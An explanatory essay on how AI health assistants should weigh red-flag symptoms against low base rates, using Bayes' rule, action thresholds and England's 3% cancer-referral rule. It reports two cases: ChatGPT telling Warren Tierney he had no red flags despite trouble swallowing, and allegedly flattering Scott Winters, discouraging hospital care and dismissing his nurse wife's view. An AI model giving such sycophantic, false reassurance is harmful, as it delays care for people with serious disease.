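# When an AI assistant should override low base rates because of red-flag symptoms

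## Base rates, red flags and the threshold for acting

A red flag is a symptom, sign or part of a patient's history, such as unexplained weight loss or blood in the urine, that guidelines treat as a reason to look for serious disease. Most people with a red flag do not have the disease it points to, but doctors investigate anyway. Many of these symptoms now come up first in a conversation with a chatbot. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 US adults surveyed, 25% said they use AI chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The companies that build these assistants have to decide how they should respond when a user reports a red flag but probably has nothing wrong. They can make the assistant follow fixed rules like those doctors use, or let it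 act on its own estimate of the risk.

Suppose a 40-year-old woman tells an AI assistant that she has had headaches for three weeks, worst when she wakes, and asks whether this is serious. The most likely explanation by far is migraine or tension headache, and an assistant that told her so would nearly always be right. But a brain tumour can cause the same pattern, which is why some lists of red flags include it. Whether she should see a doctor depends on how probable a tumour is and on how much each kind of mistake could harm her. People arguing about red flags tend not to separate these two factors.

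### From a base rate to a probability

The base rate is how common a disease is in a group, before considering any one person's symptoms. Suppose that 1 in 5,000 women of her age has a brain tumour. (This figure and those that follow are invented for illustration.) Among 100,000 such women, 20 have a tumour and 99,980 do not.

Headaches that are worst on waking can serve as a test for tumours. The test's sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who have the symptom. If that is 60%, 12 of the 20 women with tumours have these headaches. Its specificity is the share of people without the disease who don't have the symptom. If that is 97%, the other 3% of healthy women, about 3,000, have the same headaches for harmless reasons. So roughly 3,012 women have the symptom, and 12 of them have a tumour. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with the symptom who have the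 disease, is about 0.4%, or 1 in 250.

A shorter route to the same figure goes through the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a finding multiplies the odds of disease. For a finding that is present it equals sensitivity divided by one minus specificity, here 0.60 / 0.03 = 20. Zettl and Hecker (2026), in *Bayes at the Bedside*, give the rule for applying it, which is Bayes' rule in odds form:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

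Odds are the probability of having the disease divided by the probability of not having it. The woman starts at odds of 1 to 4,999. Multiplying by 20 gives 20 to 4,999. Converting back to a probability (odds divided by one plus odds) gives 20 / 5,019, again about 0.4%.

The starting probability matters more than most people expect. Zettl and Hecker give the example of a blood marker for active multiple sclerosis with a likelihood ratio of only 2.7. A raised result increases a patient's probability of active disease from 30% to about 54%. For a disease that affects 1 person in 5,000, a finding with a likelihood ratio more than seven times as high still leaves the probability well under 1%.

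The absence of the flag also changes the probability, but by less. The likelihood ratio for a missing finding is one minus sensitivity, divided by specificity, which here is 0.40 / 0.97, or about 0.41. For a woman without morning headaches, the probability of a tumour falls from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 12,000. But 8 of the 20 women with tumours don't have morning headaches, so a rule based only on that symptom would miss them.

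All of this assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the cases given a 3% probability of disease, about 3 in 100 should have it. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish this from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher estimates to people who have the disease than to people who do not. A model can rank patients by risk almost perfectly even if all its probabilities are wrong.

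### When a small probability is enough

Is 0.4% high enough to act on? The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer gave medicine its standard way of answering, and the derivation takes three lines. Let p be the probability of disease. Let B be the benefit of acting on a sick person, compared with not acting, and H the harm of acting on a healthy one. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. It does more good than harm when

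p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives it in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + B/H), which shows that it depends only on the ratio of benefit to harm. If the two are equal, the threshold is 50%. If B is 500 times H, it is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

For the woman with headaches, H might consist of a morning off work, a fee, some days of worry and the chance that a scan turns up something irrelevant. B is what she gains from an earlier diagnosis. If B is 500 times H, her 0.4% chance of a tumour is twice the threshold and justifies a doctor's appointment. Of 251 women with her symptom, one has a tumour and gains 500 times H from the appointment, while the other 250 lose H each, so the total gain is twice the total loss.

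The conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of B to H. Had B been 100 times H, the threshold would have been about 1%, and the same 0.4% would not have justified the visit. Researchers can measure parts of both B and H for a particular symptom, as they have for rectal bleeding before the age of 50, but weighing a month of delay against a needless procedure remains a value judgement. Djulbegovic and colleagues criticise the original model for not explicitly accounting for the decision-maker's values and preferences. A patient who pays for a scan out of pocket and one who watched a parent die of a late-diagnosed tumour could reasonably choose different values for B and H.

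In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds: a "testing" threshold, below which a doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher "test-treatment" threshold, above which the doctor should treat without waiting for a test. Both depend on how the action affects people. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be close to certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

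The same reasoning applies to triage, which is deciding how urgently someone needs care. Triage ends in a disposition, the level of care advised: stay at home, book an appointment, see a specialist, or go to the emergency department. Each step up has its own threshold, where H and B are the extra harm and extra benefit over the step below. Suppose a night in the emergency department does a healthy person ten times as much harm as an appointment, so 10 units. For a tumour that grows over months, arriving tonight instead of next week might add 50 units of benefit. The threshold is then 10/60, or about 17%, far above 0.4%.

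If the headache instead reached its worst within seconds, the main concern would be subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. A delay of hours matters with this condition, so the extra benefit of going tonight might be 5,000 units. The harm of the visit is the same as before, so the larger benefit lowers the threshold to 0.2%.

A red flag alone does not determine the right next step. *Standardized Definition of Red Flags in Musculoskeletal Care* (Storari, Piai and colleagues, 2025) compared the definitions in fourteen guidelines and reviews of guidelines. The definitions agreed that a red flag raises suspicion of serious disease, but they gave no clear guidance on how urgently to refer. If an assistant treats every flag as an emergency, it will over-triage, meaning that it will advise more urgent care than the reference standard calls for. Offering a routine appointment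 for the sudden headache would be under-triage. For the woman with three weeks of morning headaches, the calculation supports seeing a doctor next week and nothing more urgent, but she still needs safety netting, meaning that someone has to tell her which changes, such as vomiting or a weak arm, should bring her back sooner.

### Three policies

An assistant could answer her message with the most likely diagnosis, or it could estimate the probability of serious disease and compare that with a threshold. It could instead follow an escalation rule, a fixed instruction of the form "if this finding is present, advise at least this level of care".

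Giving only the most likely diagnosis ignores how much harm a missed disease could do. "This is probably migraine" is correct for about 250 women in 251, and would be just as correct whether a missed tumour were trivial or always fatal. Medical teaching therefore separates how likely a disease is from how serious it would be to miss it. In the general-practice framework that *Defining key questions for clinical practice guidelines* takes from Murtagh's textbook, the doctor first asks for the "probability diagnosis" and then asks which serious disorders must not be missed. *A Learning Health Care System Using Computer-Aided Diagnosis* points out that the most probable disease may make little difference to what happens to the patient, while a less likely one may have grave consequences.

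Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, suspect that language models drift towards this policy because of how they are built. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the most probable continuation of a text, and later training tunes it to what people prefer. They argue that neither stage requires the model to represent how much worse a missed catastrophe is than an unnecessary scan.

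Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, report experiments suggesting that this goes too far. They gave 18 configurations of GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models written emergency cases, asking in one query for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and in a separate query for a recommendation. From the two sets of answers they worked out the ratio of harms, miss to false alarm, that best explained each model's behaviour. Their threshold, like Pauker and Kassirer's, is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss, so a ratio of ten to one means referring anyone whose probability is above 1 in 11. With no instruction about how to weigh the two errors, the models still behaved as if a miss were worse than a false alarm, some moderately and some strongly. When the prompt stated a ratio, most of them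 moved towards it, though the Claude models moved less than the stated ratio required and the smallest models, with reasoning switched off, barely moved. So these systems already use something like a threshold. The cases did not test the situation that worries Sivanathan and colleagues most, in which the patient has left out the decisive detail.

A rule that sends everyone with a given symptom to a doctor often gives the same advice as comparing each patient's risk with a threshold, because the rule comes from doing the threshold calculation once, in advance, for the whole group. England's rule for suspected cancer rests on a referral threshold of 3%. The PERC rule for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung, is a more detailed example. The trial protocol *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* reports a testing threshold of 1.8%, calculated by Pauker and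 Kassirer's method. Below that probability, a patient is better off without even a blood test, because a positive result would lead to a CT scan that on balance does harm. In 2004 Kline and colleagues proposed eight yes-or-no criteria, including age under 50, a pulse below 100 and no recent surgery. Among patients whom doctors already considered low-risk, 1.4% of those who met all eight had a clot. This is below the threshold, so a doctor can use the criteria in place of the calculation, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5% to 3%, so the true figure could be above the threshold.

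An assistant can therefore override a low base rate without disbelieving it. The woman's 0.4% is still based on the 1 in 5,000. Under both the threshold and the rule, a symptom that is probably harmless can still warrant action.

The red-flag rule and the probability calculation can lead to different decisions for individual patients. Suppose a 20-year-old woman has the same headaches, and the base rate at her age is 1 in 50,000. Her probability is 0.04%, a fifth of the threshold for an appointment, but the rule still calls for one. Another patient has no morning headaches but has a history that puts the base rate at 1 in 100. Even after allowing for the missing symptom, that patient's probability is about 0.4%, which is high enough for an appointment, but the rule doesn't call for one.

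### What a fixed rule might add, and what it might lose

The case for rules starts from the fact that real assistants don't know every probability exactly and don't always weigh consequences as their users would. Without these shortcomings, a rule could only make an assistant's advice worse.

An AI assistant's probabilities may be poor. Van Calster and colleagues describe how a model's estimates go wrong when it is used in a different hospital, country or decade, because the base rate and the mix of patients differ. In a test on 2 million UK patients, two models of cardiovascular risk were almost equally good at separating patients who developed disease from those who didn't. At a treatment threshold of 20% risk, one selected 110 of every 1,000 men and the other, which overestimated risk, selected 206.

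Language models have no better record so far. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, which assigned probabilities to four possible actions at 135 points in 62 cases. The average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 13 to 32 percentage points across the models. At 37 of those points the correct action was to ask for more information; the best model chose it 10 times and the worst never did. The models made quick decisions with reasoning off or kept to a minimum, and they judged which action to take, not the probability of a rare disease, so these percentages do not carry over to a threshold of 0.2%. They are still a reason not to assume that a model is well calibrated. Calibration alone is also not enough. One baseline in the same study gave every patient the same probabilities, taken from the frequencies in other cases,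 and its calibration error was under one percentage point even though it could not tell one patient from another.

Yamin and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Most of their models were badly calibrated but ranked patients well. When a model ranks well, clinicians can review a sample of cases, state how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and pick the cut-off on the model's own scale that gives the best results. The model's percentages need not be accurate as long as their relation to real risk stays stable. This looks workable for emergencies, but a large enough sample is hard to get for rare diseases. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease for a precise calibration curve, which at a PPV of 0.4% means following some 50,000 people with the symptom. Storari and colleagues note that the diagnostic value of many red flags is unknown, so rules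 built on those flags also rely on guesswork.

Pressure from the user is another reason for a rule. People often arrive with an interpretation ("it is probably just stress") and want it confirmed. Sivanathan and colleagues cite evidence that tuning a model to be warmer makes it more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief, especially when the user is distressed. The model's estimate of the risk can fall a little with each reassuring remark, but a rule triggered by the finding alone is unaffected. The rule works only if the assistant learns of the finding. Sivanathan and colleagues imagine a 41-year-old woman who reports a headache since yesterday and does not mention that it peaked within seconds; the assistant never asks, and assigns her to routine follow-up. A rule about sudden headaches would have helped her only if it also required the assistant to ask how quickly the pain peaked. Requiring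 more questions can, however, lead to unnecessary ones. When You and colleagues asked one of their models separately whether it had enough information, it recognised 36 of the 37 points where it did not, but also asked for more at 54 of the 98 where it did.

Rules are also easier to audit. A hospital or regulator can read a rule, then check whether a conversation followed it by looking for the finding and the advice. A threshold depends on two hidden numbers, the probability and the cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues found that the unstated ratio varied between models and changed with the reasoning setting, in ways that clinicians could not easily have anticipated. This is an argument for writing the ratio down, which a developer can do without adopting rules, either in the prompt or as a fixed cut-off applied outside the model.

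The obvious objection to rules is that they cause false alarms. *Aspects of triage for infants*, a narrative review, cites a study of feverish children in primary care in which half had at least one alarm sign, although serious infection is rare in that setting. Long lists of flags make this worse. If ten flags each have a specificity of 97% and occur independently, about a quarter of healthy people will have at least one. Every unnecessary visit takes an appointment from someone else, and patients who have had several false alarms may ignore the next alarm. Sivanathan and colleagues worry about missed disease, but they also write that a system that responds to uncertainty by referring everyone "has replaced one indiscriminate rule with another".

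Rules also discard information. A yes-or-no rule treats the woman of 20 and the woman of 40 alike, and treats one flag the same as three, although Storari and colleagues report that combinations of flags predict disease better than single ones. A rule also fixes the relative weight of missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test of AI triage for Nigerian primary care, scores the same decisions under three sets of penalties. In the set for places with ample capacity for referrals, the penalty is 50 points for a missed emergency and small for over-escalation. In the set for places whose hospitals are nearly full, the penalty for referring a patient whom the clinic could have treated is 8 points. A rule suited to the first set would make too many unnecessary referrals under the second. An assistant that knew where its user lived could adjust its threshold if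 its estimates were good enough, which has to be shown for each symptom.

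## Two patients whom ChatGPT reassured

### Warren Tierney

Warren Tierney, a 37-year-old from Killarney in Ireland who had trained as a psychologist, developed a sore throat in early 2025 and then had trouble swallowing. He described his symptoms over several weeks to ChatGPT, which told him that cancer was highly unlikely. When he got worse, he went to an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed stage-four adenocarcinoma of the oesophagus, a cancer of the gullet that had already spread. Tierney told his story to the Daily Mail that August. Other outlets' accounts rest mostly on that interview and on extracts from the chats that the paper saw.

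The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reprints ChatGPT's central reply: "Cancer? Highly unlikely—no red-flag symptoms, stable, improving." In *ChatGPT Told a Man His Symptoms Were Fine*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Al-Sibai adds that Tierney's throat became so bad that he could not swallow even fluids, and that his father had had cancer. When Tierney told ChatGPT that he had managed to eat a cookie after starting blood thinners, it called this a "very encouraging sign". It also joked that if he did have cancer, it would write his court affidavit and buy him a Guinness. When the pain returned, he went back to the chatbot for more advice.

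Doctors also reassured him at some point, but it is hard to establish when. His wife, Dore, writes on the family's fundraising page, *Help our kids grow up with a Dad*, that doctors sent him home with reflux tablets when he first felt unwell, and that the family later had to beg emergency staff to take him seriously. She does not mention ChatGPT or give dates. MedBound Times' *A Father Trusted AI Over Doctors* puts the hospital visits before the chats, but it also places Tierney in the UK, so it is weak evidence. Mathrubhumi reports that he consulted ChatGPT instead of a doctor, then quotes Dore's sentence about the tablets without reconciling the two. The blood thinners are a small clue. Most such drugs need a prescription, so a doctor had probably seen him by the time he mentioned the cookie.

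The order affects how much blame the chatbot deserves. If the reflux tablets came first, ChatGPT was repeating a judgement that doctors had already made, although it should have treated symptoms that persist despite treatment as a stronger warning. If they came later, doctors caused part of the delay. Storyboard18's *When Chatbots replace Doctors* (2025) quotes Tierney as saying that relying on the chatbot "probably cost me a couple of months". Al-Sibai takes a similar remark to mean months of life, but Tierney seems to have meant months before he got proper care.

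He said, according to Al-Sibai, that "the statistical likelihood" of the chatbot's explanation was "actually very right", and that his case happened to be the one where it failed. He also thought the model was trying to tell him what he wanted to hear. OpenAI told the Daily Mail that ChatGPT is not intended for treating any health condition and does not replace professional advice.

### What difficulty swallowing predicts

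England's guideline on suspected cancer treats difficulty swallowing, or dysphagia, as a red flag at every age. It recommends that general practitioners offer anyone with dysphagia an urgent endoscopy, an examination of the gullet and stomach with a camera. The criteria for several other symptoms are narrower. Weight loss with reflux, for example, leads to the same urgent test only from the age of 55. The guideline did not govern Tierney's care in Ireland, but it is a fair standard for judging whether he had a red-flag symptom.

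The evidence behind the recommendation comes largely from the records of British general practices. In *Alarm symptoms in early diagnosis of cancer in primary care*, Jones, Latinovic and colleagues (2007) identified 5,999 patients who reported dysphagia for the first time. Within three years, 231 of them were diagnosed with oesophageal cancer. That PPV of 3.9% (5.7% in men and 2.4% in women) is higher than most symptoms in general practice have for any single cancer.

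The figure depends heavily on age. *The risk of oesophago-gastric cancer in symptomatic patients in primary care* (Stapley, Peters and colleagues, 2013) compared 7,471 patients who had cancer of the oesophagus or stomach with 32,877 who did not, all aged 40 or over. From the age of 55, dysphagia had a PPV of about 5%, the highest of any symptom studied. Below 55, no single symptom reached 1%. Tierney was younger than anyone in the study, so his risk was probably lower still, although his father's cancer and his worsening symptoms might have raised it.

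"Highly unlikely" was therefore a defensible estimate, since at least 99 of 100 people his age with the same complaint would probably have something other than cancer. But if he had told ChatGPT that he was struggling to swallow, "no red-flag symptoms" was false. The published extracts do not include his first description of the problem, but ChatGPT congratulated him on swallowing a cookie, which makes little sense unless he had said that swallowing was difficult. The claim about red flags probably did more harm than the estimate. A patient who hears that cancer is unlikely may still ask whether he should get checked, but if he also hears that he has no warning signs, he is likely to conclude that he doesn't need to.

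"Stable, improving" was also a poor reason for reassurance. Someone who could not get fluids down and can now eat a biscuit has still had dysphagia, and the guideline makes no exception for dysphagia that improves.

Before applying the rule, an assistant would also have had to establish whether the patient had dysphagia, in which food or drink sticks or will not go down, or pain on swallowing, which comes with ordinary throat infections. People use "I can't swallow" for both. Applying the rule to everyone who says this would send many people with tonsillitis for endoscopy. An assistant could avoid most of these referrals by first asking whether food was sticking, and for how long. After several weeks of symptoms, the two conditions should not have been hard to tell apart.

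Tierney's case also shows that a fixed rule and a probability estimate can lead to different decisions. Dysphagia passes the English guideline's 3% threshold when all ages are combined, but well under 3% of people below 55 who have it have cancer. The recommendation has no age limit, so it still covers a 37-year-old. An assistant that estimated his risk accurately and used a 3% threshold would have advised him to stay at home.

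But that threshold is a policy for specialist investigation, and an assistant deciding whether to suggest a doctor's appointment can use a lower one. Suppose his risk was 0.5%. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, acting is worthwhile if the benefit to a person with cancer is more than 199 times the harm to a person without it. People could reasonably disagree about whether the ratio is that high for an endoscopy, which is unpleasant and occasionally causes injury. Visiting a general practitioner does much less harm, and the possible benefit includes getting the endoscopy. So the rule and a well-chosen threshold would probably have led to the same advice, that cancer is unlikely at his age but trouble swallowing needs a doctor's attention now.

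### Scott Winters

In the second case, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). He alleges that advice from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, kept him away from doctors until a pulmonary embolism almost killed him. The account below is his side's, taken from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026). His lawyers chose which of several hundred messages to quote, and their version has not been tested at trial.

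Winters started using GPT-4o in June 2024, at first for geography, politics and Bible study. He had a long history of gut and pelvic complaints and felt that doctors had dismissed them. When he asked in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, ChatGPT listed possible causes, told him when to seek medical attention and recommended that he see a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such advice became rarer as he used the chatbot more, and eventually disappeared. Their own narrative contains exceptions. In June 2025 ChatGPT mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist, and it noted that some drugs could help "with a skilled provider". Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* overstates the complaint by summarising it as alleging that ChatGPT never sent him to a doctor after one early conversation.

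On 4 June 2025 Winters had a sudden dizzy spell at home and gave ChatGPT his blood pressure readings. It compared the sitting and standing figures, ruled out some conditions and said others were more likely. Four days later a worse spell forced him to stop mid-sermon. Paramedics examined him and said he appeared stable. When he consulted ChatGPT at home, it told him to "take it easy" and that he would improve. He took leave from the church and spent most of his time in a recliner because moving made him feel faint. On 10 June he could not walk to the bathroom, so he crawled. Lying on the floor afterwards, he sent ChatGPT a photograph showing the distance to his chair, and it explained how to scoot back.

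By then ChatGPT had labelled his illness dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure. It told him that he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend". When he said that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave" and wrote that most people "simply don't understand". His lawyers allege that it also drew on his faith, describing his exercises as a form of worship and his fear as "not always the voice of God".

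In late June, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told him that he would need at least "8-10 more" episodes before his condition counted as serious, and that until then he should stay in the recliner and limit his movement. Quartz describes this as the number needed to merit professional attention. In the longest passage that the lawyers quote, however, ChatGPT assured him only that he was "nowhere near the count or depth" that leads to being permanently bedbound, so he may have asked how many more attacks would disable him. Even if he did, ChatGPT gave him a number of attacks that he could supposedly wait out safely.

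If the allegation is accurate, the model invented this threshold. The number of dizzy spells doesn't measure the probability of disease or the harm a missed disease could do. Doctors don't wait for an eighth or tenth unexplained attack before examining someone who can no longer walk across a room. Each new attack was a reason to raise the estimated probability of serious disease, but under the alleged advice it only counted towards the threshold.

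On 13 July, Winters told ChatGPT about odd twinges and a tenderness in his groin. It replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" and "not something dangerous". Hours later he had chest pain, palpitations and difficulty breathing, and called an ambulance. Scans showed massive clots in both lungs.

According to the complaint, the hospital doctors gave two explanations that do not fully agree. They concluded that the embolism developed because Winters was not moving, which would make his time in the recliner a cause. They also thought that a series of smaller clots might have produced his earlier symptoms, which started before he began resting in the recliner. If so, the paramedics had missed clots too, and more rest was dangerous advice for a condition he already had. One doctor wrote that he did not believe Winters had any dysautonomia.

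OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. Pusateri also told Quartz that newer models are better at recognising when a user should seek medical attention. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* quotes a further statement in which the company argued that treating chatbots as "the whole story behind people's medical decisions" oversimplifies the issue. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o.

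The suit makes eight claims, including negligence and defective design. Winters wants damages and a court order suspending ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, until independent evaluators have reviewed its safety. The Next Web notes that courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that gives bad medical advice is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool the user misused. No ruling on Winters's claims has been reported. Five months before Winters filed, a California Superior Court judge grouped several other suits against OpenAI in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

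### A missed flag and a diagnosis that hardened

A check of a single message could have caught the problem in Tierney's case. He had difficulty swallowing, which is on a standard list of red-flag symptoms, but the model told him he had none of them. A rule requiring advice to see a doctor whenever that symptom was present would have corrected the reply, however friendly the conversation had become.

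The message at which a rule should have intervened is harder to identify for Winters. One dizzy spell with acceptable blood pressure usually has a harmless cause, and paramedics who could examine him after the second did not take him to hospital. The symptoms he reported over the next five weeks were more worrying. He described repeated attacks, then being unable to walk, then long immobility and a tender groin. Most pulmonary emboli come from clots in the leg, and doctors' scoring systems for those clots count both recent confinement to bed and tenderness along the deep veins. If ChatGPT did encourage him to stay in the chair, its advice had raised the base rate for pulmonary embolism, which it was failing to consider.

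A calculation with invented numbers shows how an assistant can keep reassuring a patient through such a sequence. Suppose that Winters began with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a clot, and that three later findings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 4. Each finding alone raises the chance to only 0.4%, well under the 1.8% at which doctors begin testing for pulmonary embolism, but all three together multiply the odds by 64 and raise the chance to 6%. An assistant that explains away each symptom as it arrives, then judges the next one against the original base rate, can keep its estimate below the threshold indefinitely while each answer looks reasonable on its own.

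Dysautonomia made this easier, because it can account for almost any new sensation. Once the model had settled on that diagnosis, it treated new symptoms as further evidence for it. ChatGPT had the facts, because its memory feature stored details of his health between conversations. The complaint puts much of the blame on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, and quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". However, OpenAI was describing an April 2025 update that it withdrew within days, more than a month before the first dizzy spell, so the admission does not show how the model behaved in June.

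The pattern allegedly continued after the embolism. On 14 July, the day after the ambulance, ChatGPT helped Winters plan a recovery at home instead of the rehabilitation his doctors recommended. When he said his wife, a registered nurse, would make him go, it replied that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation".

A list of single symptoms would have given little protection here, though a rule about tenderness after prolonged immobility might have worked on the last day. A more useful rule would be to reassess the whole history whenever a user returns with a new or worse symptom after being told not to worry, and to raise the level of care advised unless there is a good reason not to. Doctors do something similar when a patient returns for a third time with the same unexplained complaint. This rule would also have covered Tierney, who kept coming back. Its drawback is that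 anxious people return often too, and many of them are well.

Members of Winters's church wanted him to go to hospital, but ChatGPT allegedly persuaded him not to listen. Researchers have since measured how ChatGPT Health is affected when a friend instead plays the symptoms down, which is easier to study.

### What two cases leave open

Neither story shows how often this happens. According to OpenAI figures repeated by The Next Web, hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. If 200 million people asked and one in a million was dangerously reassured, that would be 200 people a week, more than enough to produce news stories like these. A failure rate a thousand times higher would produce them too. Reporters and lawyers hear from the patients who were harmed, and nobody writes about the man who was told his sore throat was probably an infection and then recovered.

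We also don't know what earlier care would have achieved. Oesophageal tumours usually make swallowing difficult only once they have grown large enough to narrow the gullet, so Tierney's cancer may already have spread when he first typed in his symptoms. Two months could have made a large difference or almost none. Winters has a stronger argument, since doctors can treat clots effectively once they find them. If small clots were causing his dizziness in June, a scan then might have prevented the crisis. But the scan would have been clear if the clots formed later, and the hospital might also have reassured him and sent him home.

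Patients whom a chatbot rightly sends to hospital seldom make the news either, but OpenAI publicised one such case two weeks after Winters sued. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026) describes a journalist in Lansing, Michigan, who expected what he took for his yearly flu to pass, but whose fatigue worsened through the spring of 2025. He entered months of symptoms into ChatGPT, which helped him recognise that he needed urgent attention, and doctors diagnosed congestive heart failure. OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling this story, as Winters's lawyers have in telling his. Aten consulted ChatGPT in the same year as the other two men, and in his case worsening symptoms led to the right advice.

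## England's 3% rule for suspected cancer

The English rule about difficulty swallowing comes from NICE's *Suspected cancer* (2015), a guideline usually called NG12. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, issues guidance to England's National Health Service (NHS). NG12 sets out which symptoms should lead general practitioners (GPs) to order a test or refer a patient. Most of its urgent referrals use the same threshold, under which a GP should urgently refer an adult whose symptom indicates at least a 3% chance of cancer. Since 2023 the target has been to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days.

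GPs can use the guideline without thinking about the 3% threshold. For example, NICE tells them to refer anyone aged 40 or over who coughs up blood for no known reason or has jaundice. These rules are less strict than the escalation rules a developer might write for an assistant, because NICE asks GPs only to "consider" a referral in some cases and lets them depart from any recommendation if a particular patient needs something else.

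### From medical records to rules

GPs could not work out the probabilities from their own experience. Hamilton (2009) points out in *The CAPER studies* that a full-time GP has about one new case a year of each of the four most common cancers, but sees a patient with a possible cancer symptom almost every day. Hospital figures are a poor substitute because GPs have already selected which patients to refer.

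CAPER (Cancer Prediction in Exeter) was a set of five studies that estimated the risks from GPs' records. The researchers used a case-control design because cancer is so rare that following everyone who reported a symptom and counting the cancers would have taken an impossibly large study. For lung cancer, they took 247 patients with the disease and matched each with five people of the same age and sex from the same practice. Research assistants coded both groups' medical records for the two years before the diagnosis. Interviews would have been less reliable, because people who know they have cancer may remember symptoms that others forget.

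A case-control study gives a likelihood ratio, but it cannot give a PPV directly because the researchers set the proportion of people with cancer. In the lung study, they chose five controls for each case, so about one in six people had cancer. Coughing up blood appeared in the records of 20% of the patients with lung cancer and 1.5% of the controls, a likelihood ratio of about 13. Hamilton then applied Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds from the 0.18% background risk of lung cancer by this ratio to get a PPV of 2.4%.

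Common symptoms predicted much less. Of the patients with lung cancer, 65% had reported a cough, but so many other people cough that the likelihood ratio was only 2. A new headache multiplied the odds of a brain tumour by 7, but the risk was still only 1 in 1,000. That is a quarter of the risk assumed earlier for the woman whose headaches were worst on waking.

NICE's committee gathered PPVs from primary-care studies like these, one cancer at a time, and wrote rules for the symptoms and combinations that reached the threshold. It mostly used the central estimates and paid less attention to the confidence intervals. Fatigue and similar symptoms can point to many cancers without reaching 3% for any of them, so the committee added up their PPVs for the separate cancers. It reconsidered any symptom whose total reached 2%, assuming that gaps in the research had made the totals too low.

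The 3% threshold is less exact than this procedure suggests. CAPER's figure for coughing up blood falls below it, yet the guideline calls for referral from the age of 40. In *Cancer incidence and competing mortality risk following 15 presenting symptoms*, Barclay, Renzi and colleagues (2024) studied the records of 1.6 million patients and found that 7.0% of the 5,984 who had coughed up blood had a cancer diagnosis within a year. The figures differ partly because Barclay and colleagues counted every kind of cancer, while CAPER counted only lung cancer. Choices like this can determine whether a symptom passes the threshold.

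The figures may also be too high for people who consult an AI assistant. CAPER's PPVs were lower than those from hospitals because people who see a GP are less likely to have cancer than people who have reached a specialist. People who type a symptom into a chatbot are probably even less likely to have it, since many of them would never have made an appointment about the symptom. But some, like Scott Winters, ask a chatbot because they have given up on doctors, so the figures could be only slightly too high, or even too low for certain symptoms. Measuring the difference would require following up chatbot users.

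### Why 3%

The 2005 guideline that NG12 replaced had no explicit threshold. NICE notes that the older recommendations corresponded to a wide range of risks, few of them below 5%. The 2015 committee wanted a lower figure so that GPs would find more cancers early. It weighed this against the side effects of tests, the anxiety they cause and the extra load on hospitals. It had no good economic study to draw on. Many reports described the cost of more testing, but the benefit of earlier diagnosis was much less clear. The committee agreed on 3%, believing that services could cope.

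Under Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a threshold of 3% means that B/H is 0.97 / 0.03, or about 32. A GP who follows the rule therefore treats the benefit of referring one person with cancer as equal to the harm of referring about 32 people without it. The ratio was 19 at the older 5% threshold, and would be 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. The ratio describes patients right at the threshold. For a symptom with a PPV of 10%, GPs refer only nine people without cancer for each person who has it.

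Using one threshold for every adult cancer implies the same ratio for all of them, which is hard to defend because earlier diagnosis helps much more with some cancers than with others. The committee considered a different threshold for cancers with a poor prognosis but decided against it because, for many of them, it had no evidence that finding the disease earlier would improve the outcome. Under the formula, that is instead a reason to set the threshold for those cancers above 3%, since B is small.

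NICE made an exception for children and young people. They have more years to gain from a cure, so the benefit, B, is larger, and the committee recommended referring them at risks well below 3%, without setting an exact threshold. If curing a child brought three times the benefit of curing an adult, and a referral did the same harm, the ratio of benefit to harm would be about 97 and the threshold about 1%. NICE also tells GPs to consider referring a child whose parent remains worried, even if the symptoms most likely have a harmless cause.

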